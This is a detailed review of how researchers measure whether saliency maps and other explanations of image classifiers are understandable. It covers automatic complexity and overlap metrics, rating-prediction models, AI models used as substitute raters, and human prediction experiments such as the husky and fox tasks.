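Agreement among the three metrics is weak evidence that they measure understandability. All three are calculated from the same list of scores without regard to position, so they would agree about how concentrated a map is even if concentration didn't help anyone understand it. LATEC's results are consistent with this. Klein and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, notably lowered complexity but did not substantially improve faithfulness or robustness. Those maps became more understandable by the benchmark's definition, but no one tested whether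 people understood them better.

### How compact the highlighted pixels are

Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, try to capture the layout that entropy and sparseness miss. Their score, Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness (MST-C), treats the top 20% of pixels as points on a plane. It joins them with the shortest possible network of straight lines, called a minimum spanning tree, and draws the tightest outline without dents around them all, called the convex hull. With *n* points, a tree of total length *L* and a hull of area *A*,

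MST-C = (n / L) × (1 / √A).

The first factor is high when neighbouring points are close together, and the second is high when all the points lie in a small area. The software multiplies the result by a constant to get more convenient numbers.

On the 16-cell grid, with neighbouring cells a distance of 1 apart and the constant left out, four bright cells in a two-by-two block have a tree of length 3 and a hull of area 1, so they score 1.33. Four bright cells in the corners have the same entropy, but their tree has length 9 and their hull has area 9, so they score 0.15. Adding a single stray cell in the corner opposite a two-by-two corner block lowers the block's score from 1.33 to 0.50, because the hull then stretches across the grid. A map with two separate areas of real evidence, such as a dog's head and tail, loses points in the same way.

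Mesgari and colleagues computed the score for 250 photographs and several networks. Grad-CAM averaged 265 on a ResNet and 198 on a VGG-16, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP stayed between 116 and 122. Most of Grad-CAM's lead on the ResNet comes from its smaller hull. In a picture 224 pixels wide, Grad-CAM's hull had about the area of a square 124 pixels wide, while the hull for Integrated Gradients had that of a square 220 pixels wide.

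MST-C tracked sparseness quite closely, with correlations of up to 0.85. To show that MST-C captures something effective complexity misses, the paper presents two maps with almost identical effective complexity, 50,172 and 50,176, but MST-C scores of 161 and 125. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a 224 by 224 image has exactly 50,176 pixels. Effective complexity had counted practically every pixel in both maps, so it could hardly have distinguished any two maps of this kind.

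The measure did not correlate consistently with the ROAD masking test or with agreement between the map and the annotated object. This is to be expected because the measure does not use the classifier, and the paper states that compactness is unrelated to correctness. It also describes legibility as "not equivalent to understandability, and rather its precursor". A person has to be able to make out the marked region before learning anything from it, but seeing it clearly does not guarantee that they will learn anything.

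Even the claim about legibility is provisional, because the paper leaves a user study to future work. In one experiment, Mesgari and colleagues made one method's maps progressively coarser by spreading the scores evenly within the first *k* layers of the network. MST-C was highest at *k* = 10, but they thought the maps looked best at around *k* = 1, which is a reason for caution about the claim. They acknowledge that the score favours blobs.

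### Overlap with human outlines

Overlap scores bring in a person's judgement, but only once, when an annotator draws a box or outline around the object. The pointing game checks whether the map's brightest point lands inside. Intersection over union (IoU) compares whole regions. After a cut-off turns the map into a marked region *M*, and with *B* for the annotated region,

IoU = area of (M ∩ B) / area of (M ∪ B),

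the area they share divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

Suppose a husky covers 30 of the 100 cells in a photograph, and the classifier recognises huskies by the snow. A correct map marks 20 cells of snow, so it misses in the pointing game and has an IoU of 0 with the dog. A program that ignored the classifier and traced the dog would get a hit and an IoU of 1. If the classifier instead uses only the dog's head, which covers six cells, the correct map has an IoU of 0.2, and enlarging it to cover the unused body would raise its score.

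These scores therefore measure plausibility, and they say something about understandability only if people understand a map better when it shows what they expected.

The pointing game is also too easy. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) applied it to 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 13 attribution methods and eight networks. The bounding boxes covered 59% of the picture on average, so a point placed at random would score about 0.59. On a ResNet-50, eight of the 11 applicable methods scored at least 0.92, and Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three other networks.

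They then used the exact outline of the object instead of a box, and measured the share of the map's total importance that fell inside it. Grad-CAM's three perfect scores became 0.51, 0.55 and 0.60, against 0.18 for a random map. On the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM only tied with VarGrad, at 0.58. This version separates the methods better, but a correct map of the snow would still score near zero.

### PASTA: predicting people's ratings

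*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) starts from people's opinions of actual explanations. The project, PASTA, covers 20 explanation methods, of which 14 produce saliency maps and six produce lists of weighted concepts, such as "wheel" or "beak". The methods explain seven classifiers on 1,000 images from four collections.

Twenty-four people in India, aged 19 to 37, rated the explanations after training in how such methods work. They saw the image, the classifier's prediction and the explanation, and answered on a scale from one to five. Four of the six questions concern the explanation as it stands:

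- Is it consistent with how the rater would explain the predicted class?
- Can it be trusted overall?
- Is it easy to understand?
- Could a large number of people understand it, whatever their background?

The other two concern how much the explanation changed after a light or a strong alteration of the image. With five raters per explanation, the collection holds about 633,000 ratings, or about 4,400 explanations per person. However, the paper's appendix gives each person's task as 147 explanations, which may be the size of a single batch.

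The raters preferred saliency maps to lists of concepts, and LIME and SHAP were among their favourite methods. On average, they rated explanations higher for ease of understanding (3.46) than for consistency with their own explanation (2.83).

PASTA provides one of the few direct checks on complexity measures. Sparser maps were rated very slightly lower for ease of understanding, with a correlation of −0.08. Maps that changed less when noise was added to the image were rated higher for ease, but the rank correlation was still weak, at about 0.19. Correlations between the ease ratings and masking tests of faithfulness were below 0.1. These correlations are across individual explanations of very different images, so they don't exclude a stronger effect between two maps of the same photograph. But they give little support to using sparseness as a stand-in for ease of understanding.

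Kazmierczak and colleagues then trained a model to predict the ratings. An existing vision-language model, which relates pictures to text, turns the image with its heatmap into a list of numbers. A small network then predicts the rating from these numbers and the predicted class. The test used images and explanation methods absent from the network's training data. The table shows the rank correlation with the most common of the five human ratings, for one of the best versions of the model and for a single human rater.

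| Question | Trained model | One rater |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with own explanation | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can be trusted | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Easy to understand | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Understandable to many people | 0.22 | 0.74 |

The comparison favors the human rater, because their own rating is one of the five used to determine the most common rating. Even so, the model is far behind the human rater, and it does worst on the two questions about understanding. Kazmierczak and colleagues use the version trained on the first question, about consistency, in all their applications. The "PASTA-score" in those experiments therefore predicts plausibility, much like an overlap score, but is learned from ratings instead of outlines.

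In one application, they changed how RISE weights its random masks. With S_PASTA for the predicted rating and S_prob for the class probability, each mask gets the weight

w = λ × S_PASTA + (1 − λ) × S_prob.

At λ = 0, the method is ordinary RISE. With some weight on the predicted rating, the maps located objects slightly better. At λ = 1, where the classifier's output had no weight, the maps marked areas with no basis in the original explanation and left out others. Such maps may be useless, according to the paper, because they don't account for what the classifier does.

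Preference ratings measure which of several maps people find clearer or more agreeable, which is useful when the maps are equally faithful, but they don't measure whether people learned anything about the classifier. The raters never had to predict its answer to another image, and they couldn't check whether an explanation deserved their trust. The paper also found that they tended to favour explanations that matched their own, so a correct map of the snow would probably have rated poorly here too.

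### AI models as substitute readers

A general-purpose AI model can also take the rater's place without special training. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, black out the parts of a photograph that a Grad-CAM map ranks low, show the rest to a vision-language model along with the classifier's label, and ask for a score from zero to five. They compared the results with their own scores for 200 images:

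| Scored by | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, blacked-out image | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini, heatmap overlay | 0.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, blacked-out image | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, heatmap overlay | 0.41 |
| Insertion and deletion | 0.35 |

Adjusting the cut-off for blacking out raised Gemini's correlation to 0.64, not far below the average correlation of 0.71 between two human scorers. The adjustment used the same 200 images, so Gemini's correlation may be lower on new images. The human scorers were the paper's authors.

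Both the people and the AI models judged whether the visible region suited the label, so their judgments again measured plausibility. Insertion and deletion measure something else, and Nguyen and colleagues concede that the comparison with these metrics is not quite fair.

Another of their experiments shows a good use for such scores. They trained 31 classifiers to tell cats from dogs, some of them on pictures in which every cat had a red dot in the corner. The share of images with a wrong prediction or a low score from the AI model helped identify the classifiers trained with the dot, with an absolute correlation of 0.70. Here, a low score for an implausible map was a warning about the classifier, and it would have been a mistake to treat it as a fault in the map.

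Other researchers repeat whole user studies with AI models as the participants. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici et al., 2024) gave seven language models the tasks from an experiment on written explanations and reproduced most of its conclusions. The results varied with the model and with whether it could see its earlier answers. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models as simulated users on a larger scale, but cautions that they do not replace studies with people.

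In the broadest test so far, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026, *Beyond Proxy Metrics*) adapted five published human studies for 14 AI models and checked whether each model ranked the types of explanation as people had. The tasks included learning to predict blood alcohol levels, deciding when to rely on a classifier, and choosing a film. The rank correlation averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.88 across models.

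That is clearly better than chance, but the measure is coarse. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ordering of three items has a 50% chance of scoring 0.5 or more. None of the five used saliency maps of an image classifier. In one, the condition called "saliency" described the importance of entries in a table of personal data.

Kenny and colleagues also explain when a ranking should carry over. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be people's average results with two explanations, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the amounts by which the AI model's averages differ from them. The order is certain to be the same if

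|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|.

An AI model that is much better than people at a task can still rank two types of explanation correctly, as long as its advantage is about the same for both. In the blood alcohol study, people reached 63.6% accuracy with one type of explanation and 61.4% with another, so the model's advantage could differ by up to 2.2 points without reversing the ranking. The margin is probably smaller still for two similar attribution methods, such as Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Research on saliency maps often compares such similar methods, and a model is least dependable as a substitute for human readers in these comparisons.

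Results for written explanations of image classification are more encouraging. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), an AI judge's scores for 192 explanations had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 with human scores, depending on the format of the explanation. But a judge that agrees with people may also be misled by plausible explanations, as people are. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that AI judges of images and text become less reliable when a wrong answer comes with a convincing explanation. A saliency map that neatly marks the dog when the classifier used the snow is one such explanation.

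Kenny and colleagues recommend using AI models to choose which explanations to test on people. Before doing this with saliency maps, it would help to know whether an AI model and a human reader, given the same maps, make the same predictions about what the classifier will do next.

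## Understandability tested with people

People can like a saliency map, agree with it or use it to predict what the classifier will do. Studies often treat these responses as one, but only a prediction test measures what people have learned about the classifier. For the classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a correct map marks ragged patches of snow. A reader may find this map ugly and disagree that snow makes an animal a husky, yet correctly predict that the classifier will call a wolf in the snow a husky. A neat outline of the dog would probably please and convince the same reader, who would then wrongly predict the classifier's answer for the wolf.

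### A test of prediction

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested how well people could predict a classifier's answers. They gathered data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and analysed the data from the 723 who passed their checks. Each person had three short sessions with one classifier that chose between two classes. In each session, they studied five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. They could look back at the five examples, so the test depended less on memory.

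Each of the three tasks had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw maps beside the examples, with a different attribution method for each group. A baseline group saw only the images and the classifier's answers. A control group saw maps from a model that predicts which parts of an image draw people's attention, without using the classifier. Any colourful map might make people study the images more carefully, and the control group shows how much of the benefit comes from that alone.

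No group saw maps for the new images, a precaution that Pruthi and colleagues also took in their student-teacher test. This kept a map from giving away the answer, so participants had to apply whatever rule they had worked out from the examples. In the two tasks with animals, the classifier was also wrong about half of the images, so participants could not succeed just by naming the right animal.

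The utility score compares each group with the baseline group. Let A be the share of correct predictions by people who have studied *K* examples with maps, and B the share for people who have studied *K* examples without them. Then

Utility-K = A / B,

and the overall utility is the area under the curve of this ratio as *K* grows. A score of 1 means that the maps made no difference. With Grad-CAM maps on the husky task, accuracy in the three sessions was 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1%, against 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for the baseline group. The three ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, and their average matches the published utility of 1.34.

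### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape, so the useful clues were finer details, such as the veins or the leaf's edge. The third was an ordinary ResNet-50 choosing between kit foxes and red foxes, two ImageNet classes that it often confuses.

| Maps shown with the examples | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
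|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient ("Saliency" in the paper) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On the husky task, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than the baseline of no map. On the leaves task, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than the baseline. No method beat the baseline on the fox task. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method overall because it is the only one that beat the baseline on two tasks. The significance tests they report compare each method only with the baseline, so the order of methods with similar scores is uncertain.

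The scores are also hard to compare between tasks, because the maximum possible score is lower when the baseline is more accurate. The baseline group averaged about 62% on the husky task and 75% on the leaves, so perfect predictions would have scored about 1.62 and 1.33. Grad-CAM closed a little more than half of the gap between baseline and perfect accuracy on the husky task, and the plain gradient closed almost two fifths of it on the leaves. The difference in usefulness is therefore smaller than it appears from their scores of 1.34 and 1.13.

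The plain gradient was among the worst methods on the husky task and tied for best on the leaf task. Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the evidence explains the difference. A gradient map breaks a large patch of snow into specks. Grad-CAM shows the snow as one region but is too coarse to pick out a leaf's veins. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

The paper also concludes from the control maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is weak, because the control maps scored slightly above 1 on the leaves and the paper reports no significant difference from the baseline on the other two tasks.

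### Where but not what

Colin and colleagues found that deletion scores, which measure faithfulness, did not explain why the fox maps failed. Across the other two tasks, the link between these scores and utility was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. Insertion scores did not predict utility any better.

They then measured how complex the maps were by compressing them as JPEG files. Simpler maps were clearly more useful on the husky task, but the leaf results were inconclusive. The fox maps were not notably more complex than the others, so complexity could not explain their failure either.

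The third explanation was more promising. The researchers cut out the patches that each method marked as most important in the two classes, and used software to estimate how similar they would look to a person. On the husky task, methods with less similar patches were more useful, apart from a tie at the bottom of the ranking. The fox patches were more alike, with similarity scores of 0.378 to 0.410, compared with 0.241 to 0.309 for the husky task.

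Colin and colleagues conclude that saliency maps show which parts of an image the classifier relies on, but not which features it responds to there. A map may mark an animal's ear without showing whether the classifier responds to its pointed tip or its narrow shape. For the husky classifier, the location is nearly enough to infer the rule, because a reader who sees the background marked will notice the snow. For two similar foxes, the reader still has to work out which detail of the marked region matters.

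The argument that maps may stop helping once the marked regions are similar enough is persuasive, but the similarity scores support it less firmly than the paper suggests. The leaf patches from Integrated Gradients scored 0.411, slightly above every fox score, yet those maps helped people. The three tasks also differ in their classifiers and images, and either difference could have contributed to the result.

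*CRAFT* (2022) explains a classifier with concepts as well as locations, and reports a significant improvement on two of the same three tasks. One group of participants saw only the general concepts, without maps showing where they appeared in each image (*Sparks of Explainability*, 2025). This group helps separate the value of seeing the concepts from the value of seeing their locations.

Colin and colleagues say the utility score captures the "understandability-completeness trade-off", but they describe completeness as faithfulness, meaning how many of the pixels marked as important drive the decision. In the head-or-tail example, a map that marked only the dog's head would score well on faithfulness even though it leaves out half the evidence. The utility score also combines both factors in one number, so readers cannot tell from a low score whether the map was wrong or merely hard to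 use.

### Noticing features without predicting the output

Saliency maps can change what people notice without improving their predictions much. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For every photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw maps of those examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. As in the utility experiment, nobody saw a map of the test photograph.

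People with saliency maps predicted 60.7% of the network's results correctly, compared with 55.1% without them. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.045) but amounts to less than one extra photograph out of 14. The network was wrong on eight of the 14, so someone who always predicted a mistake would have scored 57.1%. Participants expected the network to be right about two thirds of the time. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses.

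The maps had a much larger effect on which features people named. Participants listed what they thought the network responded to, and Alqaraawi and colleagues counted how many of these features a map could highlight, such as ears or legs. Such features made up 83.9% of those named with maps and 54.6% of those named without. This shows that the maps changed what people attended to, but not that people found the right features, because the count included any part of the animal whether or not the network used it. People without maps more often mentioned general properties such as colour. A map can hardly show that brightness or contrast mattered, so it may draw attention away from a real cause. A map also reveals little about why the network missed an animal, because in that case there is almost nothing to highlight.

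In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested how well people could predict a classifier's performance on a whole class. They analysed data from 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method whose maps look like drawings of edges. Participants then estimated how often a ResNet-50 classified photographs of that class correctly, and predicted which of six more photographs it would get right.

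| Maps | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

People shown Grad-CAM maps estimated accuracy significantly better than people shown LIME or Guided Backpropagation maps, but when predicting single photographs they did significantly better only than the LIME group. Part of this advantage may come from the display, because the Grad-CAM colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's background was faint and Guided Backpropagation had none, though every group also saw the original photograph above each map. The experiment had no group without maps, so it cannot show whether any of the three methods helped.

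### Spotting the classifier's mistakes

Some researchers test whether maps help people with a more practical task, deciding whether to accept the classifier's answer. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay participants a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a map from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation. Others saw a map from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier, or three similar training photographs with the predicted label. The researchers included some photographs they had subtly altered to fool the classifier.

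| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The three kinds of map did not differ significantly on ImageNet, although one of them, which marked the most prominent object, contained no information about the classifier. Maps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs. People with maps reached up to 88.8% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the confidence score and 80.8% for an automatic rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence. But people with the map of the most prominent object also beat the automatic rule by at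 least six percentage points, so much of the benefit may come from directing people's eyes to the object, whose name they already know.

The lay participants knew less about dog breeds, and on this task they were significantly less accurate with either Extremal Perturbation maps or training photographs than with the confidence score alone. A map that marks most of a dog's body does little to help someone tell two breeds apart.

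Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, separated agreement from prediction more clearly. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, covering Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations. In one task, participants saw a single explanation and judged whether the classifier's answer was right. In others, they saw explanations for four possible classes, with the names hidden, and had to pick the true class or the class that the classifier had chosen. The results for Grad-CAM on bird photographs were:

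| Task | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the answer is right | 72.4% | 32.8% | 50% |
| Pick the true class | 71.2% | 26.4% | 25% |
| Pick the class the classifier chose | 69.2% | 53.6% | 25% |

Participants accepted 72.4% of the right answers but also 67.2% of the wrong ones, so a single map hardly helped them tell the two apart. The last row is more encouraging, because even when the classifier was wrong, people picked its chosen class more than twice as often as they would have by guessing. But they could see the maps while choosing, so they may have picked the most striking one without learning anything they could apply to a new photograph. They also did worse on ImageNet, where they picked the chosen class 48.0% of the time when the classifier was right and 35.6% when it was wrong.

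Seeing a saliency map does not always help people identify the classifier's answer. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, told 150 crowd workers the correct label of each misclassified image and asked them to pick the wrong label that the classifier had given. Those who also saw maps were roughly 10% less accurate than those who did not.

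### Maps with a known amount of error

All the experiments so far compare maps of unknown accuracy, so poor predictions may result from a bad map or from a reader's misunderstanding. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, removed this uncertainty by inventing a classifier whose decision rule they knew. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines with a heatmap on top. Each line contained either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) that determined the answer, hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. The heatmap either covered this decisive stretch completely or was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the heatmap was in the right place.

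Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and 20 test predictions without it. The heatmap stayed visible, but its position was unrelated to the class, so it did not reveal the answer. Average test accuracy was 69.0% with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% with 85% correctness, 54.4% with 70% and 52.5% with 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Heatmaps that were 70% correct therefore helped little more than those that were 55% correct. The drop in accuracy between 100% and 85% correctness was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real effect.

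Even with perfect heatmaps, just 23 of 51 participants got at least 80% of the predictions right, and many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Baer and colleagues used signals instead of photographs so that people could not rely on what they already knew. The heatmaps showed participants where to look, but they had to work out for themselves what to look for. The results fit the explanation that Colin and colleagues gave for the foxes. Because there was no group without heatmaps, the low scores at 70% and 55% could mean either that the heatmaps misled people or that they merely did not help.

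### What people like

Ratings can rank methods very differently from performance tests. *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021) compared nine methods in three small surveys with 20 to 25 responses each. When people had to pick the true class's map out of four, Grad-CAM did best at 43.9%, and FullGrad was second to last at 23.7%, about the same as guessing. When people rated whether maps of the same kind of bird marked similar parts, FullGrad came first with 4.51 out of 5 and Grad-CAM last with 3.22. FullGrad also came second when people rated how well the maps justified the classifier's mistakes. Samuel and colleagues call the first task a test of predictability, but people had to identify the true class rather than the classifier's answer.

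Other studies also found that people's ratings are a poor guide to their performance. Kares and colleagues found no difference in trust or satisfaction between the three methods, although Grad-CAM users gave better accuracy estimates. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, about 40% of the people with 70% correct heatmaps said they understood how the AI worked, but their predictions were barely better than guessing. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. The participants in *HIVE* rated their own understanding lower after they learned their test scores. Even so, they would have chosen a classifier without explanations only if it were 6 to 11 points more accurate, depending on the risk involved.

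Researchers still rely on ratings and recognition tasks in 2026. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classifier. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) had people name an object from a map and a partly hidden photograph, then choose the clearest and most accurate map. They could not judge accuracy because nobody had told them what the classifier used. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants said which of the objects in a photograph a map pointed to, which tests whether the map is legible. The bird study in *Keeping Parts Honest* is an exception because it compares people's choices with the classifier's. Its participants were somewhat more confident when they were correct (2.95 on a four-point scale) than when they were wrong (2.32).

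The table sorts the main studies by what they measured. Studies in which people judged whether a label was right count as measuring agreement, because participants decided whether to accept the classifier's answer rather than predicting what it would be.

| Study | Liking | Agreeing | Predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues | | | Answer for a new image, map hidden |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | | | Detection in a new image, map hidden |
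| Kares and colleagues | Trust and satisfaction | | Accuracy for a class, results for six images |
| Kim and colleagues | Preference for explanations over accuracy | Whether the answer is right | Chosen class, maps visible |
| Nguyen and colleagues | | Whether the label is right | |
| Shen and Huang | | | Wrong label, maps visible |
| Samuel and colleagues | Consistency of the maps | Whether a map justifies a mistake | |
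| Baer and colleagues | Satisfaction | | Answer for a new signal, map visible |
| *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* | Sufficiency and trust | | |

### Whether automatic scores track human performance

In two studies, automatic scores were poor substitutes for these experiments. Nguyen and colleagues tested three scores that compare a map with a box drawn round the object, including the pointing game and intersection over union. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the scores' correlations with people's accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22. For Extremal Perturbation on ImageNet, and for both methods on dog breeds, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often judged the label correctly even when the map missed the object, presumably because they could see the object in the image. Kim and colleagues found almost no relation between such scores and people's confidence in the classifier's answer.

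Kares and colleagues covered more kinds of score. Guided Backpropagation had the best values on four of their seven measures, but participants using Grad-CAM performed best. They then tested, within each method, whether participants estimated the classifier's accuracy better when the maps had better scores. In seven of the 12 significant relations, better scores went with worse estimates.

Two of those seven probably come from misreading the sparseness scale. The paper treats low sparseness as a sign of a simple map, but the values look like the Gini index, where high values mean a simpler map. Guided Backpropagation has both the highest sparseness and the lowest entropy, as expected if its maps are the most concentrated. With the direction corrected, seven relations fit expectations and five do not, and simpler maps went with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME. But all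 the relations rest on only 12 classes, and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not for some classes being harder to judge than others. The relations are therefore probably less statistically significant than reported.

### Longer training, expert readers and harder tasks

The results may have been disappointing because people had too little time to learn. The utility experiment took five to eight minutes and showed 15 examples. Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend studies that last days or weeks. The session scores support this explanation only slightly. On the foxes, accuracy with SmoothGrad rose from 50.3% to 55.0% and then 61.4%, ending just above the baseline group's 58.8%. Grad-CAM started at 54.4% and ended at 54.1%. With about 30 people making seven predictions each per session, gaps of three or four points could easily be due to chance. Baer and colleagues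 found that the group with perfect heatmaps was reliably above chance by the seventh practice trial, so people do not seem to need long training to learn a simple rule.

A second reply is that most participants were lay people. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM judged 68.0% of the labels correctly, while the six who used similar training photographs scored 76.7%. The groups are tiny, but the results don't suggest that technical expertise makes maps more useful. The technology graduates in the study by Kares and colleagues also predicted wrongly 37% to 40% of the time. Expertise in the subject of the images could matter more, but none of these studies tested people who had it. A botanist, for example, might recognise what is unusual about a marked leaf edge, which is the step where lay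 readers seem to fail.

The utility experiment may also have excluded some of the people who find maps hardest to use, because participants first had to pass a practice session that checked whether they could read a map and infer a simple rule from it. A random group of lay readers might have benefited less from the maps.

The two-class tasks are the hardest to interpret. With only two possible answers, people without maps can learn much from the examples alone, so a map has less to add. Colin and colleagues picked the two foxes because the classifier often confused them, so the failure there is weak evidence about ImageNet classes that look very different. The husky task was unusually favourable to maps because the classifier relied on a single large clue in the background. Most classifiers probably fall between these two cases, so a utility score of 1.34 or 0.90 for Grad-CAM should not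 be taken as typical of either the method or its readers.

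## Whether a more complete explanation is harder to understand

Gilpin and colleagues argue that the most accurate explanations are hard to interpret and that the easiest ones often have little predictive power. A full list of a network's weights, for example, is complete but unreadable, while "the classifier looked at the dog" is easy to read but doesn't show how the classifier would treat a wolf or a dog seen from behind. Gilpin and colleagues therefore want methods to offer descriptions at several levels of detail, and researchers to judge each method across the whole range from the most interpretable description to the most complete.

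Part of a curve relating completeness to understandability is easy to compute. A researcher can allow LIME's linear model five image regions, then ten, then twenty, and record how closely it matches the classifier each time. An insertion curve does something similar for a saliency map. But both methods use the size of the explanation as a proxy for how well people understand it. Measuring understanding itself would require testing people at every level of detail.

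Gilpin and colleagues cite Herman's warning that human ratings favour simpler descriptions, so developers who rely on these ratings may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limits.

### Effort is different from understanding

Arguments for the trade-off often combine the claim that more information takes more effort to read with the claim that it leaves the reader with a worse understanding. A map with five marked regions takes longer to study than a map with one, but its reader may end up knowing more.

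*Explaining by Removing* contrasts SHAP scores, which measure the influence of every feature, with a counterfactual explanation, which shows how changing a few features would change the classification. According to the paper, the counterfactual is easier to follow but reveals less about how the classification depends on each feature. The paper cites one study in which people understood SHAP displays less often than simpler explanations and found them more demanding, and another in which longer explanations took more time and sometimes kept people from drawing the right conclusions.

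The paper also cites psychological research showing that people are more satisfied with explanations that name fewer causes, and infers that users may gain more insight from such explanations. This inference does not follow, because people can be satisfied with an explanation and learn little from it. The paper concludes more carefully that an incomplete picture "may prove more useful if the end-users are able to understand it properly". It suggests simplifying explanations by scoring groups of nearby pixels together, or by selecting a few important features without grading their importance.

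Experiments with written explanations show more clearly that complexity adds effort than that it reduces understanding. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), extra lines, terms and concepts made people slower and less satisfied but had much less effect on their accuracy. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) found that the delay depended on the kind of complexity. New concepts could add about 20 seconds to the response time, while extra length added about 10.

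*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines complexity as the effort a reader must make, although it acknowledges that the formulas in use essentially measure size. For saliency maps, this definition suggests that a second colour for evidence against the class might take a reader more effort to understand than a larger area in the first colour.

### The music recommender

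*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) varied the soundness and completeness of explanations for a music recommender. An explanation was sound if each part was true of the system, and complete if it described the whole system. The recommender found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs with 100 decision trees, each a series of questions about features such as tempo and loudness.

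Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs and received explanations on paper. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

| Soundness and completeness | Account of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Recommender's certainty | Overview of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | Sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
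| Medium, medium | One simplified tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| High, low | Sample of the real trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low, high | A tree with one question | 15 | Yes | Yes |

After each song, a researcher asked the participant why they thought the system had recommended it. The researchers used these answers and a final questionnaire to score each participant's mental model, meaning their understanding of how the system worked. They subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

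Most of the medium group scored near the bottom, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected it to do best because its explanations gave some detail without overloading anyone. Three of the four highest scores came from the group whose explanations were high in both respects, and only people in that group correctly described the song selection process in the questionnaire. The two high-completeness groups named more features that the recommender used (5.5 per person, against 4.3 in the other groups) and fewer that it did not use (4.6 against 6.3).

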